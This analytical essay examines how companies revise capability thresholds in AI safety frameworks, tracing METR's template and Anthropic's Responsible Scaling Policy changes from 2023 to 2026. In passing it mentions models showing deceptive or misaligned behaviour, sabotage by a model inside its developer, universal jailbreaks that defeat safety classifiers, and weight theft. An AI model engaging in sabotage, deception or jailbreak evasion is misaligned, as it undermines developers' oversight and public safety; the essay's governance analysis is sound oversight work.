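# Fixing in advance how AI risk thresholds may change

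## Two objections to thresholds, and the idea of fixing the revision rule

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its AI models, such as help with making biological weapons or with attacks on critical computer systems. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability. The company commits to having stronger safeguards in place for any model that reaches one. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve companies also addressed how they would update their frameworks.

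Thresholds are based on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious novice on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may deploy this model only if even determined users would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

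OpenAI's framework has a threshold of this kind, called High, for biology and chemistry. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High when it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may then deploy the model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security controls even during development.

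According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. A threshold is easy to keep when no model is near it. Once a model comes close, the company has a reason to want the threshold changed, and it begins to matter who may change it.

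### The two objections

The rationalization objection applies to thresholds that a company can change freely. It runs as follows:

1. The people who can move the threshold gain from releasing the model that is close to it.
2. The wording of the threshold, and the evidence about the model, leave room for honest disagreement.
3. By the time the question comes up, these people have seen the test results and know which value would let the model through.
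4. People in that position tend to find the reasons they need, often without noticing that they are doing so.

A freely movable threshold will therefore give way in just those cases for which the company wrote it.

Experts take the conflict of interest seriously. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 of them how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds had a mean score of 1.54, the second highest of all. The statement that AI companies alone should set them came last, at −1.43. (These scores measure how widely experts hold the worry. How often it comes true is another matter.)

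The published thresholds leave room for disagreement. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, so the same model can reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify its chosen release speed and still claim commitments much like its competitors'.

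The record of actual revisions fits the objection without proving it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments of all kinds, thresholds among them, through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Of the changes to traced commitments, 75% weakened or removed them. That alone is ambiguous, since one would see the same drift if the first drafts had promised too much. What is harder to explain innocently is that the developers' own accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, against 52% of the strengthenings. A company that has learned that a safeguard is unnecessary has every reason to mention it. (Language models did the first round of coding, and no second human coded the material independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

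*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, takes the objection to its limit by arguing that companies should act on the commitments they would have written some years ago. A developer writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. The developers may have rationalized, or they may have learned that some behaviour that was alarming in the abstract is less so once it can be studied. An outsider can hardly tell which, because honest and dishonest revisers will both write that they now understand the risk better.

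The obsolescence objection starts from that last possibility. A threshold written today depends on current tests and current ideas about how harm would occur, and both change quickly in ways that are hard to predict. A fixed threshold will therefore become wrong, and a company that keeps to it will either waste effort on harmless models or overlook dangerous ones.

The second kind of error gets less attention than the first. One example involves models that accept very long inputs, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point to in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training. With a long enough input, the model can get that knowledge from documents the user supplies, and the developer has to revise its assessment. A threshold tied to the old assumption would be too lax.

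Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that many of the evaluations and mitigations then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy, which gave him a stake in the matter, but his worry was the same. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that a bad commitment diverts safety staff from more urgent work, tempts people to satisfy the letter of a rule they find unreasonable, and turns others against safety rules in general. He accepts that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but complains that people who want companies to bind themselves consider only that risk and not the harm bad commitments do.

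### Why a simple choice makes things worse

Suppose a company permanently fixes a test score as its threshold. At first this removes all discretion over the value. But each year the score becomes a poorer guide to danger, and staff who want to get around it have better arguments for doing so. They can read the rule narrowly or test the model less thoroughly. Eventually the company will probably abandon the score while a model is waiting for release and there is no procedure for choosing a new one, which will make it easy to rationalize the decision.

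Free revision has the opposite defect. The company can keep the value current, but it makes every change knowing the results, so outsiders learn to distrust all changes, including honest ones. Karnofsky objects that many people treat any loosening as dishonourable in itself, which makes a company reluctant to correct a threshold that is out of date. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change for any reason.

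A revision rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that sets who may change a threshold, when, in which direction and on what grounds. The threshold's value can still change. The idea has two attractions. The company writes the procedure before anyone knows which model it will delay. The procedure should also go out of date more slowly than a number, because who must agree to a change does not depend on the state of the art in biology tests.

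| Device | What it settles in advance | Objection it should meet |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date or event at which the company must reconsider the threshold | Obsolescence |
| One-way ratchet | The direction of change: requirements may tighten but not loosen, or may loosen only on listed grounds | Rationalization |
| External sign-off | That a body which the proposer does not control must approve | Rationalization |
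| Amendment log | That the public can read what changed between versions, when and why | Rationalization |
| Waiting period | A minimum time between approval of a change and its taking effect | Rationalization |
| Listed grounds for change | Which kinds of evidence or event can justify a change | Both |
| Indexed value | A formula for the threshold, so that its value moves by itself | Obsolescence, and rationalization in so far as nobody has to decide anything |

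Some of these devices are common. In the frameworks that METR compared, Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements every six months, and OpenAI and Amazon promise a review at least once a year. Google DeepMind also promises an earlier update if it has reason to think its framework is inadequate. Under these promises, a company must review its thresholds, but it can also change them between reviews.

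Fewer policies list the grounds for a change. Magic, a developer of coding models, allows itself to raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that models above the threshold can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. None of the twelve update provisions that METR excerpted gives a body outside the company the power to refuse a change. A competitor clause, which lets a company change its requirements in response to what rival developers do, is also a listed ground, so listing grounds helps only if they are the right ones.

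Amendment logs vary in how much they reveal. Zhu distinguishes a redline, which marks every change in the text, from an itemised list, a narrative announcement and no account at all. With a redline, the reader still has to work out which changes matter. Developers left 64% of the material changes in Zhu's sample unidentified under a strict reading of their accounts, and 30% under a lenient reading that gives credit for a vague mention. Logs discourage bad changes but do not prevent them.

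Indexing is more common in proposals than in frameworks, at least under that name. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its past trend, and setting the threshold at a break in that trend. Nobody would then need to rewrite the threshold merely because models had improved along the usual line. (Lawmakers could do something similar with thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.)

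The devices also interfere with one another. A strict ratchet lets a company respond to a danger it had underrated but prevents it from dropping a safeguard that turns out to be pointless, so it answers half of the obsolescence objection while making the other half worse. Sign-off and waiting periods delay good changes as well as bad ones, including changes that would tighten a threshold, unless the rule treats tightening and loosening differently.

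### METR's template

How much a few of these devices achieve together depends on details, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is short enough to examine closely. It is a policy template for companies whose models are well behind the best. The company fills in scores on public tests of, for instance, general knowledge, programming and laboratory protocols. Light testing is enough while its models stay below every score and it has not trained them specially on biological or chemical data. Once a model reaches even one score, much heavier requirements apply immediately. The company must then carry out thorough evaluations and halt development if safeguards fall short.

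A committee reviews and approves any update at least two weeks before the company adopts it. The company publishes the update on adoption and keeps a changelog with links to previous versions. METR expressly allows the company to change the threshold scores through this process.

Suppose the company has set a threshold of 60% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79%. Its new model scores 63%. The launch is five days away, and the head of product wants to raise the threshold to 65%. Under the update process, the committee has to approve the change, and even if it does so the same afternoon, the new threshold can't apply for two weeks, during which the heavier regime is in force. The company also can't change the threshold unnoticed, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

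The same change would go through if the launch were three weeks away. The process does not require the committee to cite evidence about danger, or to treat a higher score differently from a lower one. It also doesn't specify who serves as the committee, so the company could give the role to the head of product. The public learns of the change on the day it takes effect, so the two weeks give outsiders no chance to object. An outside auditor receives the company's test scores every three to six months and learns when a model reaches a threshold, but has no say over where the threshold is set.

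Forecasts weaken the waiting period further. METR asks the company to estimate how much training compute would carry its models past the thresholds. This is sensible planning, but it means the company may see months ahead that its models are likely to cross them. A two-week wait gives some protection against a decision made in a panic, but very little against one the company has had time to plan.

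The template sets stricter checks on findings about a model than on changes to thresholds. Under the heavier regime, a third party must approve the company's safety argument before the company scales up a leading model, and helps make the final decision on which dangerous capabilities a model can be presumed to lack. A company that fails to persuade this third party that its model is below a threshold could still move the threshold through its own committee. It could presumably rewrite the update process the same way, since that process governs all "updates to our practices". Any revision rule that a company can amend alone has this weakness.

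METR offers the template as a basic example for companies whose models should pose little danger, and the template includes a yearly outside audit of the company's compliance with the policy. There is also a reason for the looseness. A company that couldn't revise its thresholds would soon be running its most demanding procedures on models that nobody considers advanced. The general thresholds are supposed to lie below the best scores of early 2024. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, METR's reference figures include 85.7% for a GPT-4o model from May 2024 and 91.8% for o1, a later OpenAI model.

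### Which reasons for change count

METR leaves open what would justify a change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has given reasons why companies might want thresholds to move. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a standard fixed at one point in time with an assessment of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. The Forum argues that a fixed standard could disadvantage a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that the developer might be unable to sustain the standard without industry-wide or international ones. A fixed standard also doesn't account for changes in the threats themselves, some of which have nothing to do with AI.

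A change in the threat can show that the old value was based on a wrong estimate of the danger, whereas a rival's laxity mainly shows that keeping to the value now puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. There is still a reasonable argument for counting a rival's laxity, because one company's safeguards may prevent little if a dangerous capability is already freely available. But the Forum itself warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a small amount of risk, none of them enough to cross a threshold, and the total keeps growing. One reckless developer can also shift the baseline for everyone. A threshold measured against whatever is on the market behaves like an indexed value with no floor. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing against the tools of 2021, but that baseline grows more dated every year.

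Only four months earlier, the same industry body had argued for fixing thresholds in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) bases this argument partly on time, since safeguards against biological or cyber risks may take a long time to build, and partly on accountability. It warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. The two positions are compatible if a company revises its thresholds between models but not while deciding about a model.

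Campos and colleagues give the fullest argument for that order of work. They say a developer should choose its risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, before the final training run. One of their examples is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then uses the tolerance to derive pairs of thresholds, each made up of a level of capability and the strength of safeguards required at that level. When training ends, it only has to measure the model and look for risks it missed. Campos and colleagues favor this approach in large part because it reduces delay. The developer also chooses its numbers before it knows the finished model's scores. They add that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising while mitigations become less and less adequate.

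Their scheme also offers a way to question a revision. Any two of risk tolerance, capability threshold and required safeguards determine the third. If a company raises the capability threshold without changing the safeguards, either its model of the risk has changed or it has accepted more risk. A changelog alone does not distinguish between these explanations, but others can ask the company which applies, and experts elsewhere can examine a changed risk model. The test is far from conclusive. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated its tolerance explicitly in this way, and the estimates that link the three quantities rest largely on expert judgement, which is itself open to rationalization.

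Any rule for changing a threshold, whether in a company's policy, a statute or a regulator's permit, can therefore face the same questions:

1. Who proposes the change, and does the proposer gain from the release?
2. Who can refuse it? A right to be consulted or informed is not a right to refuse.
3. In which direction may the threshold move, and is loosening harder than tightening?
4. On what evidence? In particular, does a rival's behaviour count, or only new knowledge about the danger?
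5. How soon before a release can the change take effect, and could the proposer already have known or forecast the model's results?
6. Who can see the change, in how much detail, and early enough to object?

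## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025: board approval and a public log

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had longer than any other company to revise its framework, and it publishes a log of its changes. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it significantly raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate without human help. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

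Anthropic's board of directors had to approve any change to this policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also had to publish the change before it took effect. It promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it had an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for later levels.

The promise about ASL-4 set when Anthropic had to write a threshold, while board approval and publication govern how a threshold changes. This promise was the part of the rule aimed most directly at rationalization, because Anthropic would have to define ASL-4 before it knew which product the definition would delay.

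By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the rule also named the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, as the proposers of any change. Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, both co-founders, served as Responsible Scaling Officer in this period. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a model is far enough below a threshold to be released and how to interpret ambiguous wording in the policy. The requirements for loosening the policy are no stricter than those for tightening it, and there is no minimum wait between the approval of a change and its taking effect. Apart from a clause on rivals, the rule lists no grounds for a change.

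### What the Trust can do

The board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In the policy's glossary, Anthropic describes the Trust as an external body "that is consulted on policy changes". The trustees also receive the company's reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. They cannot veto amendments, so the board could loosen the policy even if every trustee objected, and the policy would not require Anthropic to disclose the objection. None of the log entries up to version 2.2 records what the trustees advised.

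The trustees have more power indirectly, because they elect some of the directors who vote on amendments, and eventually a majority. They were slow to gain this power. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely cited a TIME report that the Trust would appoint three of the five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors, and Anthropic had not answered Lovely's question about this when the article was published.

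Even a board with a majority elected by the Trust would give the trustees only indirect control over amendments. Those directors owe stockholders the same duties as any other directors, and trustees who dislike a particular change can stop it only by replacing the people who voted for it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board still only consults the Trust on changes, although the trustees have since gained the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

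### The logged changes

Anthropic amended the policy three times before rewriting it in 2026. The policy's changelog describes fifteen changes, counting separately the two grouped under "New Capability Thresholds". Anthropic does not label the changes as stricter or looser, so the classes below are based on comparing what the company had to do before and after each change.

| Version | Change | Class |
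|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "ASL" refers only to sets of safeguards, no longer to models as well | Clarification |
| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint, which does not trigger ASL-3 by itself | Loosening |
| 2.0 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Tightening |
| 2.0 | An affirmative case replaces prespecified tests | Mixed |
| 2.0 | The interval between full rounds of testing grows from three months to six | Loosening |
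| 2.0 | General requirements replace the sixfold buffer and other fixed figures for testing | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Broad aims replace detailed ASL-3 safeguards | Loosening |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security no longer covers scaled attacks and distillation attacks | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming for internal and trusted users | Loosening |
| 2.0 | New written reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Tightening |
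| 2.0 | More internal criticism and more input from outside experts | Tightening |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes | Tightening |
| 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research in place of one | Unclear |
| 2.1 | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade replaces the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer covers a wider group of insiders | Loosening |

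Eight of the fifteen changes are loosenings and four are tightenings. The count is a poor measure of how much the changes matter, since one new threshold can matter more than several relaxed procedures. Two of the loosenings appear under headings that begin with "Clarified". One narrowed the scope of ASL-2 security, which had covered distillation attacks (training a copy on a model's outputs), and the other relaxed the rules for trusted users. Anthropic discloses both in the text underneath, but someone who reads only the headings will think that just the wording changed.

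Under version 1.0, a model counted as ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. In version 2.0, the corresponding threshold, software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, is only a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests further, publishes an update, and aims to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. Anthropic said it had chosen the old threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. It recorded this new view in the log but not the analysis behind it.

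The sixfold buffer meant that Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as training compute, and Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in it. If a model narrowly failed to trigger the tests in one round, it could be at about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, when the tests would catch it with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic said it dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. That is probably true, but without a stated buffer outsiders can no longer calculate the safety margin.

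Anthropic's review of how well it had kept to the first version, published on the page where it records updates, provides evidence about these changes beyond the log. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

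The new version then relaxed two of the requirements that Anthropic had missed, the testing interval and the buffer. Anthropic's openness about the misses counts in its favour, since a company trying to hide its motives would probably not have published them. Still, a three-day delay does not justify adding three months to the interval. The longer interval has to be justified by Anthropic's other claim, that the shorter one made teams test often instead of well. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

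The move to an affirmative case is harder to classify. Anthropic must now argue that a model is far enough below each threshold, and if it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed. This puts the burden of proof on the company, where it belongs. But one reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. Because the revision rule covers only what the policy fixes, version 2.0 lets Anthropic replace a test without a board vote, a consultation of the Trust or a log entry, even though the tests are the part it changes most often. The loss of protection is smaller than it sounds, since version 1.0 did not fully specify the tests either.

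### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It split the threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic noted in the log that it had added detail on the safeguards for each, but did not say which safeguards the original threshold had required. A reader therefore cannot tell from the log whether the lower new threshold requires stronger or weaker safeguards than the old one did. The updates page has a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for 2.1.

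The same version dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic's reason was that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining them level by level added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This scheduled review covers more thresholds than the old promise did, but it comes at a worse time. Anthropic would reconsider its thresholds while upgrading safeguards for a model it wanted to release, instead of finishing the work before the model arrived.

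In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep the earlier commitment. On the updates page, it called version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one being replaced.

Lovely's criticism concerns this change. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, 52 days after version 2.1 took effect, he pointed out that the company had once promised to define ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that the current one did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was correct, but as Obsolete noted in an update to the article, the original promise had also covered early-warning tests. Lovely accepted that companies should revise their policies, but he asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. He wanted a clear distinction between clarifying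 a commitment and reneging on it. The spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not simply update the policy at any time, because it had a defined process in which the board and the Trust had roles.

Some details of this exchange suggest that the log is a weak safeguard. After publication, Lovely had to add that Anthropic had discussed the change in a PDF linked from its updates page. He also wrote of changes significant enough to require the Trust's approval, but the Trust does not have the power to approve or reject changes. If a journalist looking for a withdrawn promise can be confused by the company's two accounts of it, most readers will be too.

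### The change to ASL-3 security

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal a model's weights. It covers attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some state-backed groups and, with exceptions, Anthropic's own employees. Until 14 May, the only insiders explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

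Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so an employee with no particular talent for theft is outside the standard if their job lets them request access. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its updates page. The number of people it excludes from the standard depends on how many can request access and on what counts as a system that processes weights, neither of which Anthropic has published.

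In the log it gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security:

- **Weapons.** The danger is that large numbers of people with basic technical training get access to an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model do not change the risk significantly.
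- **AI research.** The danger from a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work comes mostly from sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing it.

Anthropic's actions give the argument about weapons some support. Its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 concentrate on universal jailbreaks, as one would expect if the company believed its own reasoning. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges, and the company rewards outsiders who find a way past them. But the small number of capable employees is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests, because one successful theft can supply any number of users. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, explains that thieves could run a stolen model on other computers without the company's monitoring, which would give them the unrestricted access that the weapons threat depends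 on.

On 23 May the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticized the change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025), writing that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. He suspected that the exclusion could cover a large share of technical staff. If so, it also weakens protection against attackers who remain in scope, because criminal groups commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. He argued that theft also matters for the AI research threshold, because a model above it could greatly speed up the work of a less careful developer who stole it. He credited Anthropic with explaining its changes and thought most other companies' policies were worse.

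Anthropic still had checks on these insiders after the exclusion. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization, and the access expires. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files takes long enough for someone to notice. But Anthropic no longer had to show that these measures would stop a sophisticated insider.

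### Whether the log can settle the motive

When Anthropic amended the ASL-3 standard, it had known for some time that it would soon have to meet it. After launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections. It presented this as a precaution, and *Activating ASL3 Protections* stressed that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. But Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not rule out that the model needed the protections, and it wrote in its longer report that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4.

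The timing looks bad, but there is an innocent explanation. People read a security standard most closely when they have to implement it, so they are most likely to find a requirement that makes no sense just before the launch. Honest corrections would therefore tend to come at the same time as convenient ones.

The logged reasons also don't show whether Anthropic had learned something new. A company that has learned something can usually say what it was, but Anthropic cites no test, incident or study that had appeared in the six weeks since version 2.1. Its reasons are arguments about how harm would occur that it could have made in October 2024, when it last revised the scope of the same standard. Perhaps nobody had thought the question through before the latest change, but the log would read the same if the security team had reported in early May that it could not meet the old standard in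 time.

Evidence on that point came from inside the company nine months later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who had worked full-time on the policy since January 2025, recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, while others were aiming for a lower standard that did not cover such employees. He thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably met the lower one even without its limits on outgoing data.

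Karnofsky does not say that this is why Anthropic amended the standard. His account is consistent with Anthropic honestly settling an unclear rule or retreating from one it could not meet. Either way, people close to the decision were thinking about feasibility, which Anthropic's log entry does not mention. During those nine months, a reader who had only the log could have weighed the arguments about jailbreaks and sabotage but would not have known that anyone thought the stricter standard could not be met.

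The following evidence would have helped to tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | Pointing to learning | Pointing to rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of Anthropic's security against the old standard, made before 14 May | The company met it, or had temporary measures that did | The company fell short and had no remedy in time |
| The date of the first proposal to exclude more insiders, and of the analysis behind it | Before the company knew its next model would need ASL-3 | After it knew, or after a poor security assessment |
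| The share of employees newly outside the standard | A handful, as the word "minor" implies | Much of the technical staff |
| The trustees' advice | They saw the analysis and agreed | They objected, or heard of the change too late to study it |

Much of this evidence must exist, because the policy requires a report to the board and the trustees on how the company has implemented each safeguard. Anthropic also says that outside auditors examined its first design for the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions, but it has not published their findings or said which version of the standard they used. The policy's yearly outside review would not provide the missing information, because it covers compliance with procedure and not the substance of decisions. A reviewer could confirm that the board had approved version 2.2 after consulting the Trust, but the review would not cover whether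 the stated reasons were the real ones.

Anthropic has a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since describing the gaps in its defences against insiders would help a thief. That reason does not cover dates or rough proportions. Anthropic published the share of its employees who work on security, 5.2%, to show that it fell within the 5–10% it had expected the standard to require. A similar figure for employees who can request access to the weights would have shown whether the revision was minor. An outsider with access and no stake in the launch would have to read the security assessment itself and report whether the company had met the old standard.

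A waiting period would have helped without requiring Anthropic to disclose secrets. If the company had had to publish each loosening two weeks before it took effect, a change published on 14 May would have applied from 28 May, six days after the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could still have excluded the insiders, but it would have had to propose this earlier, delay the model, or release it under the existing standard.

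## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the amendments that followed

In February 2026, nine months after narrowing the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. In the old policy, version 2.2, it had promised to pause training a new model if the model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place. If stopgap measures could not make up for missing safeguards, it would withdraw a released model or delete a model's weights. It had also promised to work out the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it.

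Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced these promises with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The second gives recommendations for what every leading developer should do to keep the risk low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stricter safety levels Anthropic had planned for future models moved to the second list. Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in situations that depend on how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are.

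| Threshold | Version 2.2: required of Anthropic | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommended to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons for teams that already have experts | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and proposals to policymakers on early detection | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little, probably with RAND SL4 security |
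| Dramatically faster AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, better internal red-teaming, published reports with outside review | A similar argument that also covers malicious insiders and the models' own goals, probably with RAND SL4 security |

The demands in the last column are about as strict as the old ones. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights, and Anthropic had intended ASL-4 to stop theft by states. But Anthropic no longer has to meet these demands before it goes ahead.

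Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. It has to describe what the models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It also has to state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

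The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do in response. But if marginal risk (the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway) plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Version 2.2 did not give the trustees this veto.

Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold for automated AI research, and the published version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers then receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive has already approved the report by then, so reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot delay its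 decision. Anthropic says it may later require the review to take place before the board and the trustees consider the report.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. It can change these goals, but says it will try not to make one less ambitious merely because it is unable to achieve it. One goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything the participants in its bug bounty could find together, with a target date of 1 January 2027. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company records that it finished in October 2026 and reprints the original goal, so readers can compare the result with the promise. (Anthropic carried out the comparison with the bug bounty itself.)

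### How the procedure allowed the rewrite

Under version 2.2, the board could change any part of the policy by a vote after consulting the Trust, so removing the promise to pause required the same process as amending a footnote about insiders.

Anthropic also did not have to show that circumstances had changed. It had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without comparable safeguards, but it did not need that clause, because the board could amend the policy for any reason. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen, but it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

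The changelog is least informative about the largest change, version 3.0, for which it has two sentences and a link to a separate explanation. The updates page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, although 3.0 has so little in common with the previous version that a comparison would have helped few readers.

The rewrite also loosened the revision rule. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect, but version 3.0 lets it publish on the same day. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders who wanted to keep the pause had no notice period in which to argue for it.

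### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected it to upset people who thought Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. He points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were irrevocable.

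His more interesting argument is about the old promise's effect inside the company, where he reports pressure to declare models below a threshold when crossing it would have been very burdensome. The burden under version 2.2 was indeed heavy. Once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic would have needed security against states, to a standard it had not yet written.

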